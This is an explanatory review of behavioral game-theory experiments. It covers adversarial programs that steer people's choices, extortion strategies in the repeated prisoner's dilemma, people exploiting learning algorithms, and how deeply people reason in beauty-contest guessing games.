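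In the go/no-go task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The rare shape appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials, and the adversary controlled only which trials those were. It received no information about the person's responses. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but spread them out enough that people could not rely on one short burst of alertness. This raised errors by 23%.

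The trust game is the only one of the three in which people knowingly dealt with another player. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and chose how much to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which could return any share of it, from none to all. The adversary designed to make a profit made large repayments early to encourage investment, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

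The adversary's gain over random repayments is a better measure of how much its model of people helped than its gain over equilibrium. If both players care only about money and expect the same of each other, the trustee will return nothing in the last round, so the investor will send nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the trustee earns nothing in equilibrium. Even random repayments earn more than that, because people are willing to trust.

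In the first two tasks, people saw no opponent, because the adversary acted through the rewards and shapes on the screen. Nobody faced it for more than one session. These results show that a program can steer people who have little reason to suspect it, but they don't show how long the effect would last once people understood what it was doing.

Dezfouli and colleagues also note that an adversary may push people into situations that never arose in the ordinary data, where the learner model's predictions are poor. Johanson and Bowling found the same problem in poker, when their program learned to exploit habits that existed only in its model. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to reduce this risk, and suggest retraining the model on people's responses to the adversary.

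### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

People can also resist by refusing a profitable deal that they consider unfair. The prisoner's dilemma tests this by having two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can be worthwhile.

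In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player can force a fixed relationship between the two sides' average payoffs in a long repeated game. If the program earns an average of π and the other player earns π′, the relationship is

π′ − l = s · (π − l)

The program's designer chooses l and s. In an extortionate strategy, l is the payoff when both players defect. With s at 1/3, the program gains three cents above that level for every cent the other player gains above it. The other player still earns the most by always cooperating, so someone who cares only about money should do so. In a generous strategy, l is the payoff when both cooperate, and the program loses more than the other player when payoffs fall below that level.

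*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested four such programs on 60 first-year biology students. The strongest extortioner defected in the first round and after every round in which the student defected. After a round in which the student cooperated, the program cooperated 69% of the time if it had also cooperated in that round, and 54% of the time if it had defected. The strongest generous program always cooperated after the student cooperated, and sometimes after the student defected. Each student played 60 rounds for money, and the experimenters did not say whether the opponent was a person or a program.

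As the theory predicts, the extortionate programs earned more than the students they played. But they earned less than the generous programs, at €0.192 and €0.208 a round compared with €0.235 and €0.237. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs, half as often as against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

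Resisting the strongest extortioner by cooperating 10 percentage points less often reduced the students' earnings by €0.011 a round and the program's by €0.029. Students cooperated 81% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22% after it had defected. This habit alone penalises an opponent that defects often, so they did not need to work out the program's strategy. More than half also said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

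Extortion still earned almost twice the €0.10 or so a round that each side would have earned if both had always defected. It earned less than generosity because it relied on the wrong assumption that people would accept any terms that paid. The programs never updated that assumption. A program that learned from the students' refusals might have switched to a more generous strategy.

Later experiments between people suggest when extortion pays. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players had the power to replace a partner. Those who used it to extort earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), extortionate players earned more than generous ones only with a €10 bonus for beating their partners. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo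 (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of an equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down when players tried it in other games.

### People who exploited the programs

People can exploit a program that adapts to them in a predictable way. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had 681 people each play a market game against one of five learning algorithms. Most played over the internet. The players knew that their opponent was a program following a fixed method, but not which one.

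The person and the program each played a firm that chose how much to produce in each of 40 rounds. The price was 109 − Q, where Q was the two firms' combined output, and each unit cost 1 to make. At equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296 a round. One algorithm assumed that the person would repeat their last output, q, and produced the best response to it, (108 − q)/2, with a little random variation. A person who always produced 54 units could get the program to produce about 27, and earn 1,458 a round while the program earned 729.

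One player found something better, a repeating cycle of 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. Leaving out the random variation, it works like this:

| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The person first floods the market at a small loss, which drives the program out for a round, and then profits for three rounds while the program recovers. This cycle averages 1,520, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle of whole numbers.

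Most people did worse than this. In their first game, players averaged slightly less than the equilibrium profit against the three algorithms that neither imitated nor chose largely at random. Those who played again averaged more than the equilibrium profit against the best-response program and fictitious play. People earned more than four of the five algorithms, though luck contributed a lot to the highest profits, which came against a reinforcement learner.

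The exception was a program that copied the output of whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. If a person raised output to gain an advantage, the program copied the increase and the price fell for both. Like the extortioners, the program earned more than its opponents on average without earning much itself, and its profits fell over the game.

The market results are consistent with those of other experiments. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) reviews 90 experiments with computer players and concludes that people often learn to exploit the programs, even when the programs respond to people's choices and people initially know little about how they play. In two-player zero-sum games, people learned to exploit both fixed strategies that departed from equilibrium and quite sophisticated learning algorithms, usually over 100 or more rounds.

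This record contains little evidence about programs designed to exploit people, because economists have mostly used computer players to hold one side of a game steady. Of the 31 studies that March classes as using them only to reduce noise, 25 used programs that played some equilibrium strategy. March also cites two experiments in which sophisticated trading programs, built to earn money, outperformed people in a market where buyers and sellers continuously posted offers. In *Security under Uncertainty*, people defending against simulated attacks did worse against attackers that adapted than against attackers that chose at random.

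March also finds that people generally behave more selfishly, and more rationally in the theoretical sense, when they know they are facing programs. In shared-fund experiments, for example, people contribute about half as much when the other members are programs. A program that profits from generosity or trust may therefore earn less once people know it is a program. The students at Zhejiang University, however, could not hide their habits from the AI even though they knew they were playing one. Even the possibility of facing programs can change how people play. In one of the asset-market experiments that March reviews, price bubbles were smaller when traders thought programs might be taking part, although all the traders were human.

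## Beauty contests in laboratories and newspapers

In a p-beauty contest, a player has to predict a crowd rather than a single opponent. All the players know p in advance, and those whose guesses tie for closest to p times the average guess share the prize.

The name "beauty contest" comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investing to a kind of newspaper competition. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the winner was the reader whose choices came closest to the average preference of all the entrants. To win, readers had to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be" rather than choose the faces they found prettiest themselves.

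Nagel (1995) notes in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* that the multiplier p is in effect 1 in Keynes's competition. A player who starts from 50 and multiplies by 1 stays at 50 however many steps they take, so such a contest cannot show how far people reason. Experimenters usually set p at two-thirds or one-half instead.

### Two routes to zero

One way to reach 0 is to keep ruling out guesses that are too high to make sense. The highest reasonable guess falls from 100 to 100p, then to 100p², and so on until only 0 is left. The second step requires a player to believe that the others are rational, the third that they think everyone else is rational, and so on.

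A shorter argument shows that there is no other equilibrium when p is below 1. Suppose there were another, in which some players might choose numbers above 0, and let h be the highest number that anyone might choose. The average can't exceed h, so p times the average is below h, and a player who chooses h could improve their chances with a lower number. The argument works only if players can choose decimals. If the rules allow only whole numbers and p is two-thirds, everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium, because the target of 0.67 is closer to 1 than to 0.

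Level-k reasoning heads towards 0 as well, but from 50, so a level-k player guesses 50pᵏ.

| Steps | Highest guess left after elimination (p = 2/3) | Level-k guess (p = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 9.9 |

In a small group, the exact target is slightly lower than these figures because a player's own guess is included in the average and lowers it. If 15 other players average 50, a sixteenth player hits the target with 32.6 rather than 33.3. The difference is negligible in a large group.

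### Nagel's classroom sessions

Nagel ran ten sessions with 15 to 18 students each, mostly to see which of these routes people follow and how far they go. The students sat far apart in a large classroom and wrote their numbers on cards. The winner of each round received 20 marks, about $13. Each group played four rounds, but only the first shows how people choose before seeing anyone else's guesses.

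Three sessions used a p of 4/3, which distinguishes reasoning that starts from 100 from reasoning that starts from 50. When p is above 1, no guess can be ruled out, so a player who starts from 100 has no next step. A player who starts from 50 would guess 66.7 at level 1 and 88.9 at level 2.

| p | Students | Average first guess | Target | Level-2 guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 27.05 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
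| 2/3 | 67 | 36.73 | 24.5 | 22.2 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 60.12 | 80.2 | 88.9 |

For every value of p, guesses clustered around the numbers that level-k reasoning from 50 predicts. When p was two-thirds, Nagel counted guesses of 30 to 37 as level 1 and guesses of 20 to 25 as level 2. Almost half the students guessed in one of these two ranges, and few guessed between them. Only 6% to 10% of guesses were at level 3 or beyond. Nobody chose 0 when p was one-half or two-thirds, and only 6% chose a number below 10.

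In the two-thirds game, the overall target was 24.5. This was within the level-2 range, where about a quarter of the students had guessed, so many were close to the best reply to their group. But another 10% chose numbers above 67, which cannot win.

The target also varied between sessions, from 21.9 to 26.5 in the four where p was two-thirds. In the three where p was one-half, the targets were 11.9, 12.1 and 16.6. One strange guess can move the target noticeably in groups this small. If one student out of 16 writes 100 instead of 20, the average rises by 5 and the two-thirds target by 3.3.

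### Newspaper contests

Newspaper contests had many more participants than laboratory experiments, offered bigger prizes and gave people at least a week to think. In 1997 the economist Richard Thaler ran a two-thirds contest in the Financial Times, and other researchers ran similar ones in the Spanish business daily Expansión and the German science magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft. A later contest in the Danish newspaper Politiken drew one in every 280 Danes. Øvlisen (2009) analyses it in *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, partly in joint work with Jean-Robert Tyran.

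| Contest | Entries | Prize | Average guess | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 1,476 | Two business-class return flights from London to New York or Chicago | 18.91 | 13 |
| Expansión | 3,696 | 100,000 pesetas (about $800) | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| Spektrum | 2,728 | 1,000 marks (about $600) | 22.08 | 14.7 |
| Politiken | 19,196 | 5,000 kroner (about $1,000) | 32.41 | 21.6 |

In the three earlier contests, the most popular choices were 33, 22 and the equilibrium numbers, 0 or 1. Øvlisen puts the share of equilibrium choices in those contests at 6% to 12%. In Denmark it was about 2%, although 33 and 22 were again common. The Danish guesses also included an unusual cluster at 67, and 8.4% of them were two-thirds of 100 or higher. Øvlisen attributes the difference to Politiken's more varied readership.

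The wording of the rules may also affect guesses. The Financial Times explained the game with an example in which five people chose 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and 20 won. Nagel and colleagues suspect that this led readers to choose lower numbers, since guesses above 50 were much rarer in its contest than in the other two. The newspaper also allowed only whole numbers, because its lawyer thought that decimals would make the contest a game of luck and therefore illegal gambling.

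To estimate how many people reasoned at each level, Nagel and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the guesses from the three 1997 contests. It assigned 11% of the guesses to a cluster around 33.5, 23% to one around 22.9, 12% to one around 13.5 and 27% to one near the equilibrium. The other 27% fitted no cluster, and the model treats them as random numbers between 0 and 100. If these guesses average 50, they contribute 13.6 points to an overall average of about 23, which is more than half. To predict the target, a player therefore has to estimate how many people will enter whose reasoning the model does not explain.

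### Entrants who ran their own trials

In the Spektrum contest, 21 entrants reported that they had first tried the game on other people, such as friends, relatives or school classes. About half of them, compared with 14% of all entrants, chose a number between 12 and 17, a range that contains the winning numbers of all three 1997 contests. The trials may not fully explain the difference, because people who take this step probably think harder about the game anyway.

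One of these entrants ran his trial on an internet newsgroup, where 150 guesses produced a winning number of 14.81. He submitted a slightly lower number, 14.2, and lost to 14.7. The close match between the two contests was partly luck. Guesses in the Danish contest had a standard deviation of about 21. If guesses on the newsgroup varied as much, a random sample of 150 would estimate the target with a standard error of about 1.1. For a school class of 25, the standard error would be 2.8, even if the students were typical of the magazine's readers.

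When a maths class in Göttingen discussed the Spektrum contest, about half of the students wanted to submit their favourite numbers, and many gave up when the calculation seemed to go on for ever. A few carried on and found that the numbers kept shrinking. One student argued that the magazine's readers must be quite sophisticated, and the class entered 0.0228623, disregarding the useful evidence of how its own members had reasoned.

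Other entrants tried to change the target number instead of predicting it. One Expansión reader emailed friends asking them to enter 100 and pass the message on, so that he could win with a higher number than anyone else expected. Raising the target by one point would have taken about 76 extra entries of 100. Nagel and colleagues found similar attempts in all three contests, but these had little effect beyond producing an unusual number of 100s.

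Even a player with an accurate forecast seldom wins a contest this large. About 380 people chose numbers between 12 and 17 in the Spektrum contest, and the magazine offered one prize. In Denmark, the four winners' guesses were within 0.01 of the target. A good model of the crowd greatly improves a player's very low chance of winning.

### One level beyond the crowd

Ruobin Gong of Rutgers University gives the common advice to think one step further than everyone else, "no more, no less". Gong bases it on a party game in which 52 people tried to guess half the median guess. The median was 25, which is the level-1 guess when p is one-half, and the winners guessed 12 and 13, on either side of the level-2 guess of 12.5.

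If the crowd's level is defined by its average guess, this advice is true of every contest. Let L be the number, not necessarily whole, for which

average = 50pᴸ

The target is p times the average, so

target = 50pᴸ⁺¹

The winner is therefore always about one level beyond the crowd, even if everyone chooses at random. In that case, the average would be about 50, L would be 0, and the level-1 guess of 33.3 would win. The advice helps a player only if they can predict L before the contest.

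L was 0.8 in Nagel's two-thirds sessions, 1.1 in the Danish contest, 1.7 in Expansión, 2.0 in Spektrum and 2.4 in the Financial Times. Similar crowds can produce very similar results. According to ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, Ariel Rubinstein found a target of 24.13 when people played over the internet, almost the same as Nagel's 24.49. Nagel and colleagues also found no significant difference between the Financial Times and Spektrum contests after removing guesses above 50.

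Moving an estimate to a different crowd is riskier. The 1997 contests would have suggested a guess between 13 and 17 for the Danish one, well below the winning 21.6. In *Can You Guess What Other Readers Are Guessing?*, Wait But Why's blogger made a smaller error of the same kind. He had guessed 17 in a New York Times contest, but guessed 13 when he ran the game on his own site because he expected his readers to guess lower than the newspaper's. They did, but by less than he expected. Their 4,940 valid guesses averaged 22.96, and the winning number was 15.

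Counting levels is also less precise than predicting the average. For example, in a game where p is two-thirds, 20% of a crowd might guess 50, 40% might guess 33.3, 30% might guess 22.2 and 10% might guess 14.8.

| Level | Share of the crowd | Guess | Points added to the average | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50 | 10.0 | 29.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 33.3 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 30% | 22.2 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
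| 3 | 10% | 14.8 | 1.5 | 6.2 |

The average is 31.5 and the target is 21.0. Level 2 wins, level 3 loses by reasoning one level too far, and an equilibrium player who guesses 0 misses by 21 points. The crowd's L is 1.14, lower than its members' average depth of 1.3 levels, because the gaps between successive guesses shrink at each level, which gives the shallow players more influence on the average.

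In a crowd of 100, the 30 level-2 players would share the prize. A newcomer who knew the exact proportion of players at each level could guess 21 and win all of it.

The winning level depends on the mix of players. If half the level-1 players had chosen 0 instead, the average would have been 24.8 and the target 16.5, and level-3 players would have won. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many entrants will play the equilibrium, and this share varied widely between the newspaper contests.

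### Two players and larger groups

With only two players, neither has to predict the other's guess. The target, two-thirds of the average, is below the midpoint between the two guesses, so the lower guess is always closer. If the guesses are 20 and 50, for example, the average is 35 and the target is 23.3. A player who chooses 0 never loses, and ties only if the opponent also chooses 0.

In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) tested this version on first-year students in Barcelona. Of the 132 students who played it before any other version, only 13 chose 0 in the first round, and 28 chose numbers above 50. Their guesses did not differ significantly from those of students who started with the 18-player version.

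Someone who chose 0 against a randomly selected student from this experiment would have won outright about 90% of the time and tied the rest, earning 95% of the prize on average. Two equally good players would average 50% each, so the students' mistakes would have given the equilibrium player an extra 45% of the prize. No other guess does better against any opponent, so modelling the opponent cannot increase the winnings. In a large group of people who guess as these students did, 0 would earn almost nothing.

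The change from one case to the other is gradual. In *A Population-Centric Approach to the Beauty Contest Game*, Harper (2010) considers N players who all reason to the same level and a newcomer who reasons m levels further. The newcomer wins if the target is below the halfway point between the two guesses, which requires

1 + pᵐ > 2p(N + pᵐ)/(N + 1)

One or two extra levels always win, whatever the size of the crowd. More than two can also win if the group is small or p is low. For an unlimited number of extra levels to be safe, p must be below 1/2 + 1/(2N), so in a very large crowd it can be no higher than one-half. With p at two-thirds, Harper's condition gives these limits:

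| Opponents | Most extra levels with which the newcomer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No limit |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 or 6 | 4 |
| 7 to 24 | 3 |
| 25 or more | 2 |

Against exactly three opponents, any finite number of extra levels wins, but a guess of exactly 0 only ties.

A newcomer therefore has some room for error if everyone else makes the same guess. In a large crowd where everyone else guesses 33.3, the target is about 22.2, and a level-3 guess of 14.8 wins because it is closer to the target than 33.3 is. But guesses in real crowds vary, as in the mixed example, and someone else has usually guessed 22.

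### Confusion, beliefs and limited ability

A player might guess 33 because of limited ability, doubts about how far other people will reason, or a misunderstanding of the rules. The reason does not affect the target in a single contest, but it does affect how the same people will play in the next one.

Some entrants did adjust for other people. Nagel and colleagues took a random sample of 50 comments from Spektrum readers who had described the reasoning that leads to 0. Of these readers, 21 submitted a number between 0 and 1, and 29 chose a higher number because they expected others not to reason as far. Most of the 50 still guessed too low because they overestimated how far others would reason. Their guesses averaged 6, and 80% were below 10, while the winning number was 14.7.

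In the two-player game, doubts about an opponent are no reason to choose a number above 0, yet 90% of the students did. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that most people who guess above 0 in larger groups have not worked out the game themselves.

About a year after the Danish contest, Øvlisen had 1,520 of its entrants play a two-player version against a computer that they knew would pick a number at random, so they did not need to form beliefs about other people. Fewer than 12% chose 0, and the average guess was 27.8, even though the players could read a newspaper article explaining the original game beforehand.

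In this version, guessing 28 instead of 0 cost a player only about one krone on average, because 28 still beats the computer about 72% of the time and the organisers picked just one of the 1,520 pairs at random to play for the 5,000 kroner. If players had understood the game and not cared about such a small loss, they should often have chosen numbers just above 0, but guesses between 1 and 10 were rare.

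The 175 people who solved the simpler game by choosing 0 against the computer had averaged 18.8 in the original contest, compared with 33.5 for the others. But they had been only about as likely as entrants overall to come within five points of the target (24% compared with 23%), and 45% of them had guessed more than five points too low.

Confusion about the instructions explains part of the pattern. Øvlisen accepts that many more people would have chosen 0 if the rules had said that the lower number wins. Ability also seems to matter. In the original contest, entrants who had finished high school came nearly four points closer to the target than others of the same age, sex and income. They were also more likely to choose 0 against the computer.

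Many people who guess a level-k number may not have reached it by level-k reasoning. A single guess cannot show how a player reasoned, so Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types*, asked 106 American online workers to play with six values of p at once: 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. A level-2 player who starts from 50 would answer 4.5, 8, 12.5, 18, 24.5 and 50. Other starting points and mixtures of levels give different numbers, but a player's guesses should still rise with p along a curve that never becomes less steep, and reach 0 when p is 0.

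Only about a quarter of the workers fitted this pattern. Hahn and colleagues treat that as an upper limit, because a player could produce such a curve without reasoning in steps. Some workers raised their guess by the same amount each time p rose, even for the larger jump from 0.7 to 1, and many copied the example numbers from the instructional video. The data were noisy, and nearly a quarter of the workers were too close to the borderline to classify confidently. Still, predictions of a worker's guess at one value of p, based on the level inferred from another, would often have been wrong.

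## How people's depth of reasoning shifts with opponents and experience

People making first-round guesses are new to the game and know little about the other players. A forecast based on those guesses can fail once people gain experience or learn who they are facing. The size of the error depends on what has changed and on whether the forecast is for a whole crowd or one person.

### Repeated rounds

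Nagel's students averaged 36.7 in their first two-thirds contest, so the target was 24.5. If such a group learns its average after every round and everyone then guesses two-thirds of it, the target falls by a third each round. The target falls faster if everyone reasons two steps from the last average instead of one, guessing four-ninths of it.

| Round | Target if everyone takes one step | Target if everyone takes two steps |
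|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 2.1 |

People in this example reason no further in round four than in round two, but they start from a lower number. A player who still guesses 24.5 in round four therefore misses by 17 points in one case and 22 in the other. A forecaster does better to estimate how many steps people take from the last result than to predict the same number again.

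The equilibrium guess of 0 also gets closer to the target with repetition. It misses by 24.5 points in round one and by less than 8 in round four. It still loses to any guess above 0 and below twice the target, so a player who predicts the crowd well can keep winning prizes after the gap has become small.

*(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games* (Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel, 2019) reports that guesses reach equilibrium mainly when the same people play several times. The speed depends on p, the size of the group and whether the target uses the mean or the median. The paper also cites an experiment by Slonim (2005) in which newcomers kept joining the group and guesses stayed away from equilibrium. A first-round forecast should therefore stay accurate for longer when newcomers keep joining than when the same people keep playing together.

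Guesses change much less when people play again without hearing the result. In *Can auctions select people by their level-k types?* (Choo, Kaplan and Zhou, 2019), 144 students in Shanghai played a two-thirds contest twice with no feedback in between. Guesses fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. About 60% of the students changed their guess by five points or less, which is under half the distance between a level-1 and a level-2 guess. Weber (2003) found that guesses do drift down without feedback over a longer series of contests.

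### Beliefs about opponents

People may also change their guesses depending on who they think they are playing. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*. First-year students at New York University played a two-thirds contest in groups of eight for a prize of $10. Some played against each other. Others each faced seven economics graduate students trained in such games, who had made their choices a few days earlier while playing among themselves. The rest each faced seven computers that they knew would pick numbers at random.

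| Opponents | Students | Average guess | Median guess | Share at level 1 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow students | 91 | 35.1 | 33 | 51% |
| Graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 27 | 55% |
| Random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 33 | 49% |

Students playing against the computers did not have to guess how far the others would reason. The best guess was 31.8, the exact level-1 answer in a group of eight, but only 49% of the students chose a number between 30 and 37. Agranov and colleagues conclude that about half the students could not do even one step of reasoning, though some may not have tried very hard in a classroom game that took under ten minutes.

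About the same share of students reasoned at all whoever their opponents were, but the ones who reasoned did so more deeply against graduate students. One in ten guessed below 1 against graduate students, compared with none against fellow students.

In a further test, 54 students at the University of British Columbia each made eight guesses, one for every mixture from seven computers to seven graduate students. The overall average fell from 38.6 to 30.8 as graduates replaced computers. This modest decline hides two very different groups:

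| Type of student | Share | Average guess against seven computers | Average guess against seven graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered their guesses as graduates replaced computers | 43% | 34.3 | 16.2 |
| Moved up and down without a pattern | 44% | 46.4 | 45.4 |

Most of the remaining students gave the same number every time.

The students who lowered their guesses had looked like level-1 players against the computers but went about two steps deeper against the graduates. Their average guess of 16.2 is the best reply to opponents who average about 25. The usual level-k model makes no prediction for this situation, because it assumes each player expects the others to reason less deeply than they do. To apply it, Agranov and colleagues had to add an assumption about how people imagine someone cleverer than themselves.

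A little under half the students stopped reasoning where they did because of their beliefs about their opponents, and their depth changed as soon as the opponents did. A similar number reasoned to the same depth whoever they faced. An exploiter who treats a shallow guess as a fixed limit will therefore be wrong about the first group, who are also the most able to respond.

People adjust less when they have to work out who their opponents will be. Before the second contest in Choo and colleagues' experiment, groups of 24 students bid for eight places in it, each of which came with a bonus. In one version, the bonus was the average guess of eight random students from the first contest, and in the other it was 100 minus that average. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and a level-2 player 33, so the first version should attract higher bids from shallow reasoners and the second from deeper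 ones.

The auctions sorted people as predicted. Bids rose with guesses in the first version (a correlation of 0.47) and fell with them in the second (−0.42), so winners would face unusually shallow reasoners in the first and unusually deep ones in the second. But the guesses students submitted for use if they won did not differ significantly between the versions, so there is no sign that they foresaw this. Someone who did foresee it could have predicted the target better than the other players.

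### Giving up a sure win

A player in a large beauty contest has little to lose by relying on a model of the crowd. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent’s Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied a game in which acting on a model of the opponent means giving up a certain win. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses. The second player can always win by making the first player's move and their own reply add up to four.

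Winning from the second position paid 200 points, winning from the first paid 500, and losing paid 50. Before each game both players named the position they wanted, and the computer carried out one of the two choices at random. Asking to go second was safe for anyone who understood the game. Going first could pay more, but only if the opponent made a mistake. If the chance of winning from the first position is q, going first earns an average of

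50 + 450q

This exceeds 200 when q is above one-third.

Rampal had 74 students play 12 rounds among themselves while another 80 played an unrelated game. In the first round, 78% of the 74 asked to go first, but by the twelfth, fewer than 3% did. The two groups then mixed for eight rounds, and Rampal told each player whether their opponent was experienced.

In each of the first four mixed rounds, experienced players asked to go first significantly more often against novices than against each other. They were not doing this out of generosity, since they went on to win in all 15 cases where an opponent's mistake gave them a winning position.

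The gamble of going first earned more only in the first two mixed rounds, when experienced players facing novices averaged 216 points going first and 194 going second. An average of 216 means winning about 37% of the time, barely above the break-even point. From the third round on, going second earned more because the novices were learning. The experienced players noticed and asked to go first less and less often.

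Players in a losing position also tended to remove only one item, which makes the game last longer. This makes sense against a novice, because people made far more mistakes with six to eight items left than with two to four.

In a second experiment, with 13 items and 102 new students, Rampal did not reveal who was experienced. Everyone first played a nearly identical game against a computer that never made mistakes, and the experienced players saw how their next opponent had done. They were more likely to ask to go first against someone who had just lost to the computer. Over the six mixed rounds, going first against these opponents earned more on average than going second. The players who had done best in training responded most strongly to their opponent's result against the computer.

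The advantage lasted longer than in the first experiment, perhaps because a recent result is a better guide than the label "inexperienced", which soon goes out of date. But Rampal also made the game larger and so harder to learn, and either change could explain the difference.

### Chess skill and general ability

Bühren and Frank (2010), in *Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares*, ran a beauty contest with more than 6,000 chess players, from amateurs to world-class players. Grandmasters have spent years working out what an opponent will do next, but they guessed much as other people do, even when they played only against others of about their own strength. Bühren and Frank conclude that the players' skills are specific to chess.

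Some of the players later estimated what the target had been among people with different chess ratings. Agranov and colleagues report that these estimates tended, though only weakly, to be lower for stronger players. But the players already knew the overall target, so their answers are a poor test of how well they would have predicted it.

Experiments with the centipede game support the same conclusion. In this game, two players alternate, each choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. A first player who reasons back from the end should take it at once. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that people played differently against a student than against a chess expert, and concluded that players were judging their opponent's rationality. Rampal points out that players may instead have expected students to be more cooperative. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) found little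 correlation between how people played the centipede game and how they played winner-take-all games that also require reasoning back from the end.

General intelligence is more clearly linked to beauty-contest guesses. In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) describe a study by Burnham and colleagues (2009) that gave people a 20-minute test of cognitive ability. Low scorers' guesses averaged close to 50, while high scorers guessed much closer to 0. Choo and colleagues list three more studies that link cognitive ability to level of reasoning.

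A lower guess is not always better. Some ability clearly helps, since an average of 50 shows no strategic reasoning. But a clever player can guess too low, as many did in the Spektrum and Danish contests.

Before a series of games, Georganas and colleagues also gave 116 students at Ohio State University five short tests, including intelligence questions, a memory test and a test of recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes. The scores mostly did not predict a student's level in the games. Some students changed their strategy when told that they faced the highest scorer in the room, but neither their own scores nor their levels predicted which students changed.

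None of these studies measured how accurately the same people predicted others in two different games, so the evidence on whether that skill transfers is indirect. That evidence gives little reason to expect someone who is good at one strategic game to judge people well in another.

### Whether a person's level carries over

If a person's level of reasoning were a stable trait, an exploiter could measure it in one game and use it in the next. In an experiment by Georganas and colleagues, students played ten two-player games from two families without learning any results as they played.

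Four of the games were undercutting games, in which each player picks a whole number. In one, the numbers run from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 by choosing one less than an opponent who picks 2, 3 or 4, or by choosing 4 against an opponent who picks a higher number. A level-1 player chooses 4, a level-2 player chooses 3, a level-3 player chooses 2, and anyone who reasons further chooses 1.

The other six were guessing games. Each player had a range of allowed numbers and a multiplier, and earned more the closer their guess was to their multiplier times their opponent's guess.

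| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected by chance | Player with the higher level stays higher | Order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 45.3% | 13.2% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| All undercutting with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% | 22.7% | 25.0% |

The last two columns compare pairs of students and leave out ties. Within the undercutting games, a student's level in one game was a useful predictor of their level in the next, though still wrong about two times in five. Within the guessing games, it was almost useless. A student's level in one family of games predicted their level in the other no better than chance, and did not predict which of two students would reason further.

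Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several rules of thumb for choosing a strategy, and that different games bring out different ones. Poor measurement may also be part of the explanation. In the guessing games, only 14% of choices exactly matched the predictions for levels 1 to 3 or the equilibrium, so a statistical model had to assign most levels from approximate matches. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's earlier experiment (2006) with similar games, 49% of choices matched exactly. Their participants had longer instructions and first had to pass a test on finding the best reply.

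Other studies have found more consistency. Chong and colleagues (2005) had people play 22 games of a single type, and a person's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half. Levels also rose as the session went on. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, a student's first guess was related to how much they later bid. Guessing and bidding are different tasks, but both depended on the student's beliefs about the same contest.

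### Predicting a crowd and predicting one person

Crowds are easier to predict than individuals, at least for a familiar game and a familiar kind of player. Agranov and colleagues compare their students' first guesses with those in three other experiments, including one by Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998). The four averages lie between 35.1 and 38.9. A forecast of 37 would have been within two points of every average, and the target calculated from it would have been even closer to the actual target each time. But guesses within each experiment had a standard deviation of 20 to 25, so the same forecast would typically miss an individual student's guess by about 20 points.

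A group's average guess is easier to predict than one person's, because high and low guesses partly cancel out. The average of a group of eight is still hard to predict, since it has a standard error of about 7 points.

Having more people does not help when something moves them all in the same direction, as experience and changes in the rules do. Benhabib and colleagues let people choose any number, positive or negative, instead of one between 0 and 100. The equilibrium was still 0, but first guesses were much closer to it than in the standard game. They attribute this to the loss of the midpoint, 50, as a natural place to start. They also paid people according to their distance from the target instead of giving a prize to the winner, but earlier experiments had found that this makes no difference.

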